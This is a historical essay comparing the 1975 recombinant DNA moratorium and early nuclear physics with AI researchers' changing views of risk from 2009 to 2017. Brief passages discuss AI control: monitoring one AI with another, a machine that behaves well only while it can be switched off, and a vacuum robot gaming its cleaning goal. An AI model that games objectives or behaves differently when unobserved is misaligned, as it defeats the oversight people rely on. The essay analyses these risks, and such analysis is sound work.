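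AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, among them Margaret Boden, Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. It also lists David Waltz, one of the few earlier forecasters of HLMI, but not Vinge, Joy or Kurzweil. After several months of email and phone calls, 19 members met at Asilomar on 21 and 22 February 2009.

Horvitz and Selman (2009) summarised the findings that August in a short interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. One of the panel's three subgroups, on "pace, concerns, control", reviewed the idea of an intelligence explosion and popular fears about machines. The panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The subgroup suggested telling people outside the field that such radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining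 why scientists felt comfortable. It also wanted to turn attention to shorter-term problems that people could act on.

Horvitz and Selman gave no probabilities or dates, so nobody can say whether the panel was right. "Unlikely" might have meant a 10% chance within a century or a 0.1% chance, and the difference matters a great deal for a disaster of that size. They gave almost no argument beyond the slow pace of the field. Some members still wanted research to define an intelligence explosion better and understand how likely it was. This was consistent with doubting that one would happen, but it was premature to recommend reassuring the public before anyone had done that research. More usefully, the members agreed that people should study how to understand and verify the behavior of complex systems.

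The members did not all agree about the pace either. David McAllester, an AI theorist, told the computer scientist Lance Fortnow that machines could out-think people within a couple of decades and certainly would eventually. Fortnow disagreed, but reported McAllester's views in Computational Complexity's *The Singularity* (2009). McAllester expected that people would first converse easily with computers, which they would notice when automated help systems became helpful, and that an intelligence explosion would come later. People did come to converse easily with computers, in roughly the setting he predicted.

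Another subgroup studied shorter-term problems. Its members worried that criminals or hostile governments would write malicious software that could learn. Such a program might study a person or an organisation for a long time and then secretly do damage. They knew of no such attack, but they recommended research on defences without waiting for evidence of one. The New York Times reported that the researchers also discussed speech synthesis that could pass for a real person. Criminals have since used cloned voices for fraud, so the panel judged these dangers well. The recommendation also shows that the members did not object in principle to preparing for a danger nobody had yet seen, though they were readier to do so when it looked like an extension of existing computer crime.

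The remaining subgroup considered law and ethics. It asked who would be liable when an autonomous system did unexpected damage, and how people would respond to machines that seemed to care about them but had no feelings. Horvitz had built such a system. When a mother told it that her child had diarrhoea, the face on the screen said it was sorry to hear that. A doctor praised the system and said he had no time for sympathy himself.

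Mitchell had arrived thinking Joy's and Kurzweil's predictions were far off. He said the meeting made him want to speak out more, particularly about how much personal data companies and governments were collecting.

### Where the likeness ended

Horvitz and Selman wrote that they chose Asilomar mainly because it was a "fabulous place for a reflective meeting". They also wanted to recall the geneticists' sense of social responsibility and to produce a report as clear as theirs. "However, the symbolism stops there," they added. The geneticists had needed to deal urgently with fast developments during a moratorium, whereas AI had made steady progress that its own researchers called "somewhat disappointing in its pace".

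This was a fair reason to think that no danger was imminent, but a weaker reason to think that this would remain true for long, as the geneticists' experience shows. Grace found no sign that anyone had foreseen the methods that made recombinant DNA easy. Baltimore, who would probably have known of such a prediction, told her that they had taken him completely by surprise. Molecular biologists in 1970 could also have pointed to years of steady progress, and three years later they were asking the academy for help. Likewise, AI researchers could not tell from a disappointing decade how long it would take someone to find methods without the limits of the existing ones.

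The geneticists could also prepare safeguards quickly. They went from the Gordon Conference to national guidelines in three years because they were a small group, most of them had the same funder, and laboratories that handled dangerous germs already used many of the precautions. AI researchers had no comparable precautions for a machine that resisted control, so slow progress was a weaker reason for them to wait.

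Berg, who won a Nobel Prize in 1980, thought the AI researchers were right to discuss the subject publicly. He told The New York Times that scientists should involve the public before opinions harden, as happened with genetically modified food.

### Grace's comparison

In 2015 Grace made a more systematic comparison for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. She had asked Alexander Berger of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, why preparing for dangers from AI seemed unpromising to him, and took six features of the problem from their conversation. If the geneticists had faced a problem with the same features and still dealt with it well, there would be less reason to be pessimistic about AI.

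| Feature | Recombinant DNA in 1975 | AI, as Grace judged it in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| A new kind of problem | Partly, since the organisms were new but dangerous microbes were not | More so, since nobody has experience of government by machines |
| Few leading scientists worried | No, leading scientists organised the response | Closer to yes, since AI researchers rarely led the work |
| Complicated prediction | Yes | Yes, about equally |
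| Response useful only against the predicted danger | Mostly, apart from better laboratory safety | Mixed |
| Little chance to learn by trial and error | Yes, because nobody can recall an escaped microbe | Yes |
| Action fifteen years or more ahead | No | Mostly yes |

Her comparison gives little weight to one way the geneticists could learn. They allowed the apparently safer experiments to go ahead behind barriers, and each one that passed without trouble gave them a little evidence about the riskier ones. This evidence led the NIH to relax its rules. Such evidence is useful only if the cautious experiments resemble the dangerous ones. A weakened bacterium in a sealed laboratory still resembles an ordinary one, but a machine that behaves well while people can easily switch it off may behave differently when they can't.

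One of the two most important differences is who was worried. Krimsky wrote that the signatures on the moratorium letter read "like a Who's Who in molecular biology", and three of the five conference organisers won Nobel prizes, Baltimore later that year. The signatories could ask their colleagues to stop because they were stopping too, whereas most people warning about AI in 2000 or 2009 had no laboratory whose work they could stop.

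The other difference is timing. Grace found almost no evidence that anyone at the 1975 meeting was preparing for dangers fifteen years away. Baltimore recalled that the participants spent little time on anything more than five years off. Every category in their rules, including the experiments they deferred, covered work that people could already do. Their most distant worry was industrial production, and the first clinical trials of insulin from altered bacteria began only five years later, in 1980. Maxine Singer, another organiser, wrote in 1978 that predicting when science would achieve particular things was "a foolish exercise doomed to failure", and that making policy for them was premature. McCarthy had made a similar argument in 1972, for leaving policy on human-level AI until people knew more. The 2009 AI panel's focus on the near future was therefore consistent with the geneticists'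 example.

The geneticists did not try preparing decades ahead, so we cannot learn from their case whether that works. But their case shows that scientists will make sacrifices to avoid a danger they think improbable and cannot measure, if an experiment planned for next month might cause it.

### Whether 1975 was a success

The accidents that the geneticists feared never happened. Grace concludes that the conference did not avert the danger, since there was hardly any to avert. Berg told her that the members of his committee believed the experiments "probably had little or no risk", though none of them could say that the risk was zero, so they had expected a safe outcome. That outcome still counts slightly in favour of people like Watson, who had thought the risk even smaller.

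Scientists disagree about whether the geneticists should have known in 1975 that the risks were lower than they feared. Watson came to regard the attempt at self-regulation as a mistake. Berg later said that they had overestimated the risks, but that it was sensible to be cautious with no data. Researchers now know that microbes in nature constantly take up foreign DNA, which supports Davis's argument, but in 1975 they did not know how common this was. Accidents of the kind they feared are possible. Church gives the example of researchers who added a gene to a mousepox virus, expecting to make it less harmful, and made it deadlier. He still thinks that making something dangerous by accident is very unlikely, because it would also have to escape and survive.

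It is unclear how much the rules would have helped if the danger had been real. Grace imagines an organism that escapes about once a month and precautions that halve the rate. The precautions would prevent half the harm if the organism gave people a stomach ache, but would only delay the end by about a month if it destroyed civilisation. The rules could have dealt with moderate dangers, and scientists could have moved an experiment to a stricter level if it looked worse than expected, but nobody knows whether they would have stopped most of the research. Some participants opposed any restriction on science in principle, and many had careers that depended on continuing. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his concerns if they had threatened his own work.

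The meeting did make laboratories safer. Many of the scientists rushing into the field had trained as biochemists, and experienced microbiologists were horrified to see students pouring gallons of live culture down the drain. The guidelines forced the newcomers to learn better habits, which also protected them from natural germs. But the meeting also delayed research, and Baltimore thinks worry about engineered weapons probably drew attention away from natural pathogens, which he still considers the more promising choice for a biological weapon.

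The claim that the fears of the 1970s proved groundless can apply only to accidents. Soviet scientists used recombinant DNA to engineer weapons, which became known after the Soviet Union fell. Excluding weapons from the meeting's agenda probably made little difference, since a conference in California could not have stopped a secret military programme.

Given what people knew in 1974, the moratorium was a good decision. It delayed a short list of experiments for about seven months, and the rules that replaced it could be relaxed later. But its success is weak evidence that scientists can stop a technology that turns out to be dangerous, because they never had to stop this one after the meeting.

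Berg doubted that the method would work again. In 2001 he wrote that the scientists had acted before opposition hardened, and that newer disputes involved too much money and too many conflicts over values. The fiftieth-anniversary meeting gives his view some support. About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 to discuss biotechnology, and Cobb reports that they could not agree on a joint statement. They instead published 27 separate appeals, each supported by at least a tenth of the participants. The AI panel of 2009 did not try to stop any research, and a moratorium would already have been harder to arrange than it had been for the geneticists. Horvitz and Selman noted that advanced AI methods were becoming available to developers well outside the research community, and no meeting of leading researchers could speak for those developers.

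## Nuclear physicists before the bomb, 1933 to 1945

The geneticists of 1975 dealt with experiments that people could already do, but forty years earlier the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had tried to prepare for a much more distant danger. In 1933 he thought of a way to release the energy in atoms, a prospect that the world's most eminent nuclear physicist was then dismissing. Twelve years later the United States dropped atomic bombs on two Japanese cities. Writers on AI cite this case more than any other to show that experts can fail to see that a development is near.

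### Rutherford's "moonshine"

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Reports of his words differ. The Times, as quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), reported him saying that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". The report in *Nature*, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), called such hopes "the merest moonshine". *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) gives a more careful version, in which he spoke only of "the means at present at our disposal" and "our present knowledge". But a note in Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968) goes further, quoting him as believing that people were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy well enough to give it commercial value.

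He was right about the methods available at the time. In 1932 two of his colleagues had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electron volts (a unit of energy), but only about one proton in 100 million split a nucleus. If each proton carried a million electron volts, the experimenters put in about six million times as much energy as they got out.

Rutherford had also been hearing promises about atomic energy for thirty years. In 1900 a chemist wondered whether radium would soon light bicycle lamps, and a few years later people claimed that an ounce of it could drive a car around the world. Badash and colleagues think Rutherford probably made the remark because such talk irritated him.

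The historian John Jenkin has argued instead that Rutherford played down atomic energy on purpose because he feared a terrible weapon. Some evidence supports this. Around 1930 Rutherford told a senior British defence official that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence, and in a 1936 lecture he said that the neutron "opens up new possibilities". But he had once privately assured an old friend that there was nothing to fear and that he slept soundly, and he had no obvious reason to mislead his friend.

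### Szilard's idea and the patent

Szilard, who had fled Germany that spring, read about the speech in a newspaper. He recalled that he was crossing a London street when he thought of using neutrons. They have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough lump of it could keep a reaction going by itself. He had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities, so he could picture the consequences.

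Szilard did not know which element, if any, would sustain a chain reaction. He suspected beryllium, but only because a published figure for the mass of helium was wrong. He wanted £2,000 to test all 92 elements and could not get it. According to Hargittai, in *Leo Szilard*, Szilard was later glad of this, because an early success in Britain might have helped Germany build the bomb first.

In the spring of 1934 Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction, and he later assigned it to the British Admiralty. He said he did this to keep the idea secret. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, thinks Szilard mainly hoped the authorities would pay for the research, but they were not interested. Wellerstein also defends the physicists who ignored Szilard, because the patent relied on a kind of reaction nobody had observed and mixed one good idea with several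 bad ones. He thinks nobody in 1934 had a good reason to believe it would work.

By the end of 1938 Szilard agreed with them. On 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent.

### Fission and the number that mattered

That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, an element little more than half as heavy. Hahn's former colleague Lise Meitner, a refugee in Sweden, worked out with her nephew Otto Frisch that the uranium nucleus had split in two. Each split, or fission, released about 200 million electron volts, whereas even a very energetic chemical reaction releases only a few per atom. When Frisch told Niels Bohr, the leading theorist of the atom, Bohr struck his forehead and said, "Oh, what fools we have been!" Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had been splitting uranium with neutrons since the mid-1930s without realising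 it.

To tell whether fission could drive a bomb or a power station, physicists needed to know how many neutrons came out each time a nucleus split. If each fission leads to two more, one fission becomes 2, then 4, 8 and 16, reaching about a thousand after ten steps and a million after twenty. After eighty steps, the chain would have split nearly a kilogram of uranium, in roughly a millionth of a second. If each fission leads on average to slightly less than one more, the reaction dies out. The table starts with 1,000 fissions.

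| Further fissions caused by each one | After 10 steps | After 20 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 349 | 122 | 5 |
| 1.1 | 2,594 | 6,727 | 117,391 |
| 2 | 1 million | 1 billion | 1 billion billion |

Each fission releases about 2.5 neutrons on average, and at least one of them must split another nucleus to keep a chain reaction going. The reaction can therefore continue despite losing up to 60% of its neutrons. Some always escape through the surface of the uranium or are absorbed by nuclei that do not split. A bigger lump loses a smaller share because it has less surface for its volume. The critical mass is the mass at which the reaction just sustains itself.

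Szilard, now in New York, borrowed $2,000 from an inventor he knew to rent a gram of radium for a neutron source. On 3 March 1939, in one afternoon at Columbia University, he and Walter Zinn saw that fission released neutrons. Measurements that spring gave 2 neutrons per fission in New York and 3.5 in Paris. Either figure meant that a chain reaction was possible in principle, and physicists could now work on reducing the loss of neutrons.

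### Fermi's 10%

A month before that experiment, Szilard had asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to tell Fermi, who had also moved to Columbia, that a chain reaction might lead to bombs and that they should keep the subject secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why, he said there was only a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction could follow. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said 10%. Rabi replied that 10% was not remote "if it means that we may die of it". The story comes from Szilard, who told it some twenty years later.

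Fermi's estimate was too low, but it is a weak example of an expert failing to see what was coming. He gave it before anyone had measured the neutrons, while he was setting up his own experiment to look for them, and he accepted the result within weeks. He and Szilard disagreed mostly about what to do until then. Szilard recalled that both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. Rabi's remark supports Szilard, since a 10% chance of such a weapon justified keeping quiet for a few weeks.

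Other physicists made worse arguments. When a colleague suggested to Frisch that a chain reaction might be possible, Frisch reasoned that if it were, uranium ore would not still be in the ground. He overlooked that people could purify uranium and arrange it in ways that nature seldom does. Robert Oppenheimer gave a mistaken proof that fission itself could not happen, but he changed his mind when he saw the evidence on a screen, and he was soon talking about bombs.

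Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942.

| Date | Judgment | Time until the first reactor |
|---|---|---|
| September 1933 | Rutherford calls hopes of atomic power moonshine | 9 years |
| January 1936 | Bohr says the goal looks more remote the more physicists learn | 7 years |
| December 1938 | Szilard gives up on a chain reaction | 4 years |
| February 1939 | Fermi puts the chance of one in uranium at 10% | 4 years |

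### Secrecy and the letter to Roosevelt

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, proposing that physicists in Britain, France and America publish nothing if fission released neutrons. He and his allies won over Bohr, several British and American physicists and the editor of the *Physical Review*. Fermi disagreed but accepted the majority's view. Joliot-Curie's team published anyway, in *Nature*, on 18 March. Szilard wanted the others to stay silent, so that Joliot-Curie would fall behind and have to join them, but the head of physics at Columbia decided to publish too, partly because he believed the news had already leaked to Illinois. In fact the physicist there who knew about it had promised Szilard to keep it secret.

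On 22 April the Paris team published its figure of 3.5 neutrons. Two days later two German chemists wrote to their War Office about a possible explosive, and within a week a conference in Germany had decided to secure the country's uranium. The British government began looking for uranium in Belgium. One laboratory's refusal was enough to defeat the plan. Unlike the later moratorium on recombinant DNA, the plan required rivals to give up credit for a discovery.

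In July Szilard and his fellow physicist Eugene Wigner told Albert Einstein about chain reactions, which Einstein had not heard of. Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt dated 2 August 1939. Roosevelt received it in October and appointed a committee. At its first meeting an army officer said that it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good, and that morale won wars. Wigner replied that in that case perhaps the army's budget could be cut, and the officer agreed to $2,000 for graphite. Szilard noted with disbelief that from the end of June 1939 until the spring of 1940, nobody in the United States did a single experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium.

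Hargittai repeats the common view that the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, but Wellerstein thinks it made little difference. The turning point came from Britain, where Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated in 1940 that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of the rare isotope uranium-235, instead of tons of uranium. A British committee reported in 1941 that the United States could build one. The chairman of Roosevelt's committee did not share the report, and a British visitor had to persuade Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, in person. In late 1942 Bush began the push to produce bombs, which he expected around the start of 1945. The first was ready in July 1945, so he was nearly right about the date, though Wellerstein calls that something of a coincidence. Bush had expected a cost of $400 million, but the project cost $2 billion.

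In 2015 Grace studied whether Szilard had really predicted a dangerous technology and reduced its risk. *New report*, a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives her conclusions. Szilard correctly predicted the chain reaction, the enormous power of the bomb and its possible importance in the war with Germany. His patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military. His campaign for secrecy probably slowed the German project on average, but this may not have mattered, because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons. The letter led to the committee, which does not seem to have sped up the later work. So Szilard forecast well but had much less influence than the popular story suggests. Wellerstein thinks his most important achievement was to get physicists to screen their own papers, a practice that gradually turned into wartime secrecy.

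### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

Physicists had speculated about destroying the world by accident since at least 1903, when Rutherford playfully suggested that the right detonator might turn the planet into helium. In 1922 the chemist and physicist Francis Aston considered whether an experiment could detonate all the water on Earth, and called the chance too remote to take seriously. In 1939 a Harvard physicist called the idea of blowing up the world "eyewash".

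In 1942, during work on the bomb, Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat, which would set off more fusion, until the atmosphere had burned. As with neutrons, the outcome depended on whether gains exceeded losses, this time of energy. Hans Bethe calculated that the hot air would radiate energy away faster than fusion could replace it. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller gave a fuller analysis in a 1946 report, after the bombs had been used. They found that losses exceeded gains at every temperature they considered, even on assumptions chosen to make ignition easier. They still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

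These physicists took a very unlikely catastrophe seriously enough to calculate whether it could happen before they acted. They could do so because they already knew a good deal about how nuclei react and how hot gas radiates. The main remaining risk was that they had made a mistake, and physicists of the same calibre did make one later. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with a force of about 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one of its ingredients. The atmospheric calculation was also secret, so the people whose lives depended on it could not check it or object.

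### The "fire alarm" argument

Stuart Russell, in talks and in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, has stressed the short gap between Rutherford's speech and Szilard's idea, which he puts at less than a day. Szilard gave no exact date, and Badash and colleagues order the events differently, placing an unsuccessful visit to Rutherford before the idea about neutrons. Even if Russell is right about the timing, Szilard had only identified a condition that some unknown element might meet, and finding such an element took more than five years.

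Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, used the case for a broader argument in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017). He began with a 1968 experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concluded that people hesitate mainly because they fear looking foolish, and that a fire alarm helps because everyone hears it and so knows that it is acceptable to leave.

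He argued that nothing will do this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at human level. Any sign that it is near will be open to dispute. Leading researchers will not notice either, because they judge the distance by how hard the work feels with their present tools, and it always feels hard. He described asking a panel of famous researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He concluded that people should start work on safety at once, because waiting for agreement would mean waiting too long. He repeated Russell's comparison that if astronomers saw aliens due to land in thirty years, nobody would put off thinking about it.

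Fermi is one of Yudkowsky's main examples. Yudkowsky wrote that in 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. That follows roughly from Fermi's estimate of 10%, but it leaves out that Fermi held the view for only a few weeks, before the measurement. Yudkowsky also wrote that a year later Fermi thought nuclear power might be fifty years away, but admitted that he had lost the source. Without a source, the claim should not count as evidence. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an online supplement to the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, goes straight from Szilard's idea of 1933 to Fermi's "Nuts!" without mentioning the five years or the discovery of fission in between. Readers could easily conclude that Fermi was rejecting the 1933 idea, which would make him look much more obstinate than he was.

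The essay is also unfair to Rutherford. Yudkowsky compared him to an engineer who resents people thinking his job is easy, but Rutherford had numbers to support his view. But he had no reason to think that the next method would have the same limits as the one he knew.

### Objections to the comparison

People remember Rutherford's judgment because it turned out to be wrong. In 1922 Aston said that fusing the hydrogen in a pint of water into helium would release enough energy to take an ocean liner across the Atlantic and back. Glaser (2025), in *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies*, counts at least 45 companies still trying to make fusion a commercial source of power. Quotations about fusion alone would suggest that physicists expect too much. Physicists also disagreed about fission. In 1934 the Soviet theorist Lev Landau said that if somebody found a reaction in which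 neutrons released more neutrons, "one is all set".

Yudkowsky partly anticipated this objection. He conceded that people also said "fifty years" when the event really was fifty years off, and claimed only that it feels much the same to them whether the event is near or far. The history supports this more modest claim. Szilard had good reason to watch for a chain reaction, yet he gave up in the same month that Hahn and Strassmann found evidence of fission. But if experts' sense of distance is a poor guide to when something will come, their doubts are not evidence that it will come soon.

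Physicists also knew from theory what to measure. A chain reaction needed more than one neutron from each fission, so an afternoon's work could change their minds, as it did Fermi's. AI researchers have no equivalent number for human-level intelligence, and no agreed calculation of the risk of losing control like the one physicists made for the risk of igniting the atmosphere. AI is therefore less likely to have a moment like March 1939, when the experts quickly came to agree. This difference supports Yudkowsky's argument about alarms, though it weakens the comparison with physics. Yet the physicists' alarm did not work very well either. Szilard had assumed that he would have no difficulty interesting people once he had shown that fission released neutrons, but the American government then did almost nothing for a year.

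The war explains much of the speed after that. In April 1939 Bohr said that making a bomb would take "the entire efforts of a country". He was close to right about the effort required, but he did not expect any country to make that effort. In peacetime the six years from that remark to the bomb might have been twenty. A forecaster therefore has to predict how much people will spend as well as what is physically possible. AI could advance quickly even without a war because, as Glaser points out, private companies and international competition now drive such technologies. He adds that nuclear equipment is bulky and governments controlled it from the start, while software is versatile and spreads through ordinary life. These differences make nuclear history a doubtful guide to any international agreement on AI.

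### The race with Germany

The physicists who pressed for an American bomb believed they were racing Germany, but Germany decided against a full-scale bomb project in 1942. Americans made a similar mistake in the late 1950s, when they built missiles quickly to catch up with a Soviet force that the Soviet Union had decided not to build. In *Are you really in a race?*, Haydn Belfield argues that the main result in both cases was to speed up dangerous developments on one side alone, and he wants people who think they are in a race to check first that they are.

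The fear of Germany was reasonable in 1939. According to Badash and colleagues, Germany was then the only great power with a military office devoted solely to fission. By late 1942, when the United States began its main effort to produce a bomb, the fear had become much less accurate. The physicists could not easily have known this, because both countries were by then keeping their work secret, as Szilard had wanted. The project continued even after it became clear in late 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who was working on the American bomb at Los Alamos, then asked to leave, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.

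## How AI researchers changed their minds between 2009 and 2017

In the five years after their 2009 panel at Asilomar, which had doubted that machines would get out of control, many AI researchers came to think that human-level AI was approaching. No single experiment changed their minds the way the neutron measurements of 1939 had changed Enrico Fermi's. Bart Selman of Cornell, who had chaired the panel with Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, was one of the people best placed to observe the shift.

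### Selman's slides

In *Intelligence Explosion*, slides for a talk, Selman recalled that the panel had seen a need for careful study but "no high urgency for immediate action". Its members had found the warnings, which came from outside AI, too alarmist. He wrote that five years later sentiment had changed among "a good fraction of AI researchers", and that progress appeared to be speeding up dramatically.

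The slides are undated, but they share their full title, "Intelligence Explosion: Science or Fiction?", with a session held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, on 4 January 2015. The programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists Selman as one of the session's four speakers.

Selman did not say how large a fraction he meant, and he later claimed more than he could support. In a project summary reprinted in Kumar (2016), *AI Researcher Bart Selman*, Selman wrote of a "general consensus" that progress was accelerating, and that researchers expected human-level AI within one or two decades. His dates conflict with a survey of the most cited researchers, more than half of whom thought that even a 50% chance of human-level AI was over 25 years away (Dafoe and Russell, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*). So the slides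 are good evidence of what Selman thought and was hearing from colleagues, but not of what most of the field believed.

### Perception, neural networks and money

Selman's main reason was that machine perception was "starting to work (finally!)" after more than fifty years. Researchers had developed programs for planning, reasoning and search assuming that something else would describe the world. Before a planning program could work out how a robot should fetch a cup, a programmer might have to enter that the cup was on the table and the door was shut. Selman said that even Stanley, the driverless car that won a desert race in 2005 for Sebastian Thrun's team at Stanford, drove around "blind". Once machines could get such facts from a camera or microphone, they could use decades of existing methods in ordinary surroundings.

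A modest improvement in perception can make a large difference to planning, because a plan usually depends on many facts at once. Suppose a household robot's plan works only if the robot correctly identifies twenty objects. If it is right about each object 90% of the time, it gets all twenty right only 12% of the time. At 99%, it gets them all right 82% of the time, so the same planning program becomes useful. Selman's own example was RoboBrain, a project to build a shared store of knowledge for robots. Its robots learned to recognise what people were doing from video, anticipated what they would do next and planned sequences of hundreds of actions.

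Much of the improvement came from neural networks. Selman wrote that their core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. He thought this supported the view of Hans Moravec, who had based his forecasts on the growth of computing power. He also admitted that researchers had not predicted the advance, and that many had moved away from neural networks. The 2009 panel had based its doubts largely on the field's slow pace, which neural networks then changed. Having missed this breakthrough, researchers should have become less sure of their forecasts, whether of slow or fast progress, since they could not know how soon the next would come.

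Companies were also investing at what Selman called "a scale never seen before in our field". Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* reported that Google had paid $400 million for the AI company DeepMind in 2014, and that as many as 170 start-ups were working on AI by January 2015.

Selman expected the next big advance to come from combining perception, learning, reasoning and planning. This view gained some support soon afterward, in March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with search, beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Progress in language was a larger surprise. Selman had listed language among the "important unknowns" and gave as an example the sentence "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam." To know that "it" means the table, a reader has to know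 that Styrofoam is weak. Large language models now handle such sentences about as well as people do, and they learned to do so mostly from text. This took far more computing power and data, which Selman had correctly identified as the cause of progress, though he expected them to produce it in a different way.

### Two contrasts with recombinant DNA

Selman wrote that more researchers now saw human-level AI approaching, but they did not agree on what to do about it. He said their position differed from that of the geneticists of 1975 because the geneticists' experiments had posed immediate risks to researchers and the public, and because physical containment and bans on certain experiments could reduce those risks a good deal.

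He thought AI researchers might agree to ban a particular product, such as drones that kill without a human decision, but that restricting the technologies inside it would be much harder. Face recognition already existed, and self-driving cars and automatic trading needed autonomous systems as much as weapons did. A geneticist could study a dangerous organism in a sealed laboratory, but nobody could sell self-driving cars while keeping the technology contained.

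Selman therefore preferred to build safeguards into the systems. Researchers might prove mathematically that a system's behaviour would stay within certain limits, or have a separate AI "watch" the system while it ran. He acknowledged that proofs would be difficult for machines in unpredictable surroundings. The second approach works only if the watching AI can follow what the other system is doing and people have some reason to trust the watching AI.

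### Bostrom's book and the Puerto Rico conference

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, about machines much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. According to the website BioEdge, the book was a New York Times bestseller, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates endorsed it. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell wrote that it had its impact because it explained clearly why such machines might do enormous harm and why people should start on the problem well in advance. Bostrom wrote that his argument did not assume the field was "on the threshold of a big breakthrough", but he also compared humanity to small children playing with a bomb and said that people could hear it ticking faintly. Readers who knew only that comparison could easily think he was predicting a disaster soon.

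The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reported that many prominent AI researchers found Bostrom's basic views implausible, or a distraction from nearer problems, at a time when AI could barely guide a robot to open a door.

The Future of Life Institute, a new group concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held its first conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015, without journalists. Selman, Horvitz, Russell and the three founders of DeepMind were on the organising committee. Unlike most people who had given earlier warnings, DeepMind's founders ran their own laboratory. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, whom the 2009 panel had discussed but not included, joined the discussion after Selman's talk, as did Eliezer Yudkowsky. The conference led to a call for more research rather than a halt.

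That call was an open letter, which over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies extreme risks. They included the president of the AAAI, the society behind the 2009 panel. The letter eventually had 11,251 signatures, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). It claimed a broad consensus that AI was "progressing steadily", a much milder claim than Selman had made to the conference. It called for research on getting the benefits of AI while "avoiding potential pitfalls". Someone worried only about self-driving car accidents could sign that, so the signatures show little about how many researchers feared losing control of AI.

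The research agenda behind the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), began with near-term subjects such as unemployment, privacy, autonomous weapons and legal liability. It then explained why even a mathematical proof would not make a machine safe. Such a proof shows only that the machine will meet certain requirements if the world meets certain assumptions. The assumptions may be false, or the requirements may not be what people really want. A robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible can do this by emptying its container on the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again. Norbert Wiener had made this point in 1960 with his bottle factory example, but the agenda listed it as a problem for engineers to solve.

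Russell and colleagues' long-term list included machines that repeatedly modify themselves, a hard subject partly because Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a formal system from proving in any straightforward way that an equally powerful system is reliable. They argued that the work was worth funding if there was a "non-negligible" chance of human-level AI in the foreseeable future, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. The comparison is imperfect because a householder knows roughly how often houses burn down and that the insurer will pay, whereas nobody knew how likely the danger from AI was or how much the research would reduce it.

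Still, very little money went into studying the risks of AI. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), two of the main groups studying them had budgets of about $1 million a year each. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants, a fortieth of what Google had paid for DeepMind. The insurance argument easily justifies spending on that scale, though it would not by itself justify stopping research on AI.

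### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, a member of the 2009 panel who was now chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, did not share Selman's new view. In a March 2015 interview, still available as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said both might be serious problems in hundreds of years, but he could not usefully work on either yet. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, quotes a shorter version from the next year: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars."

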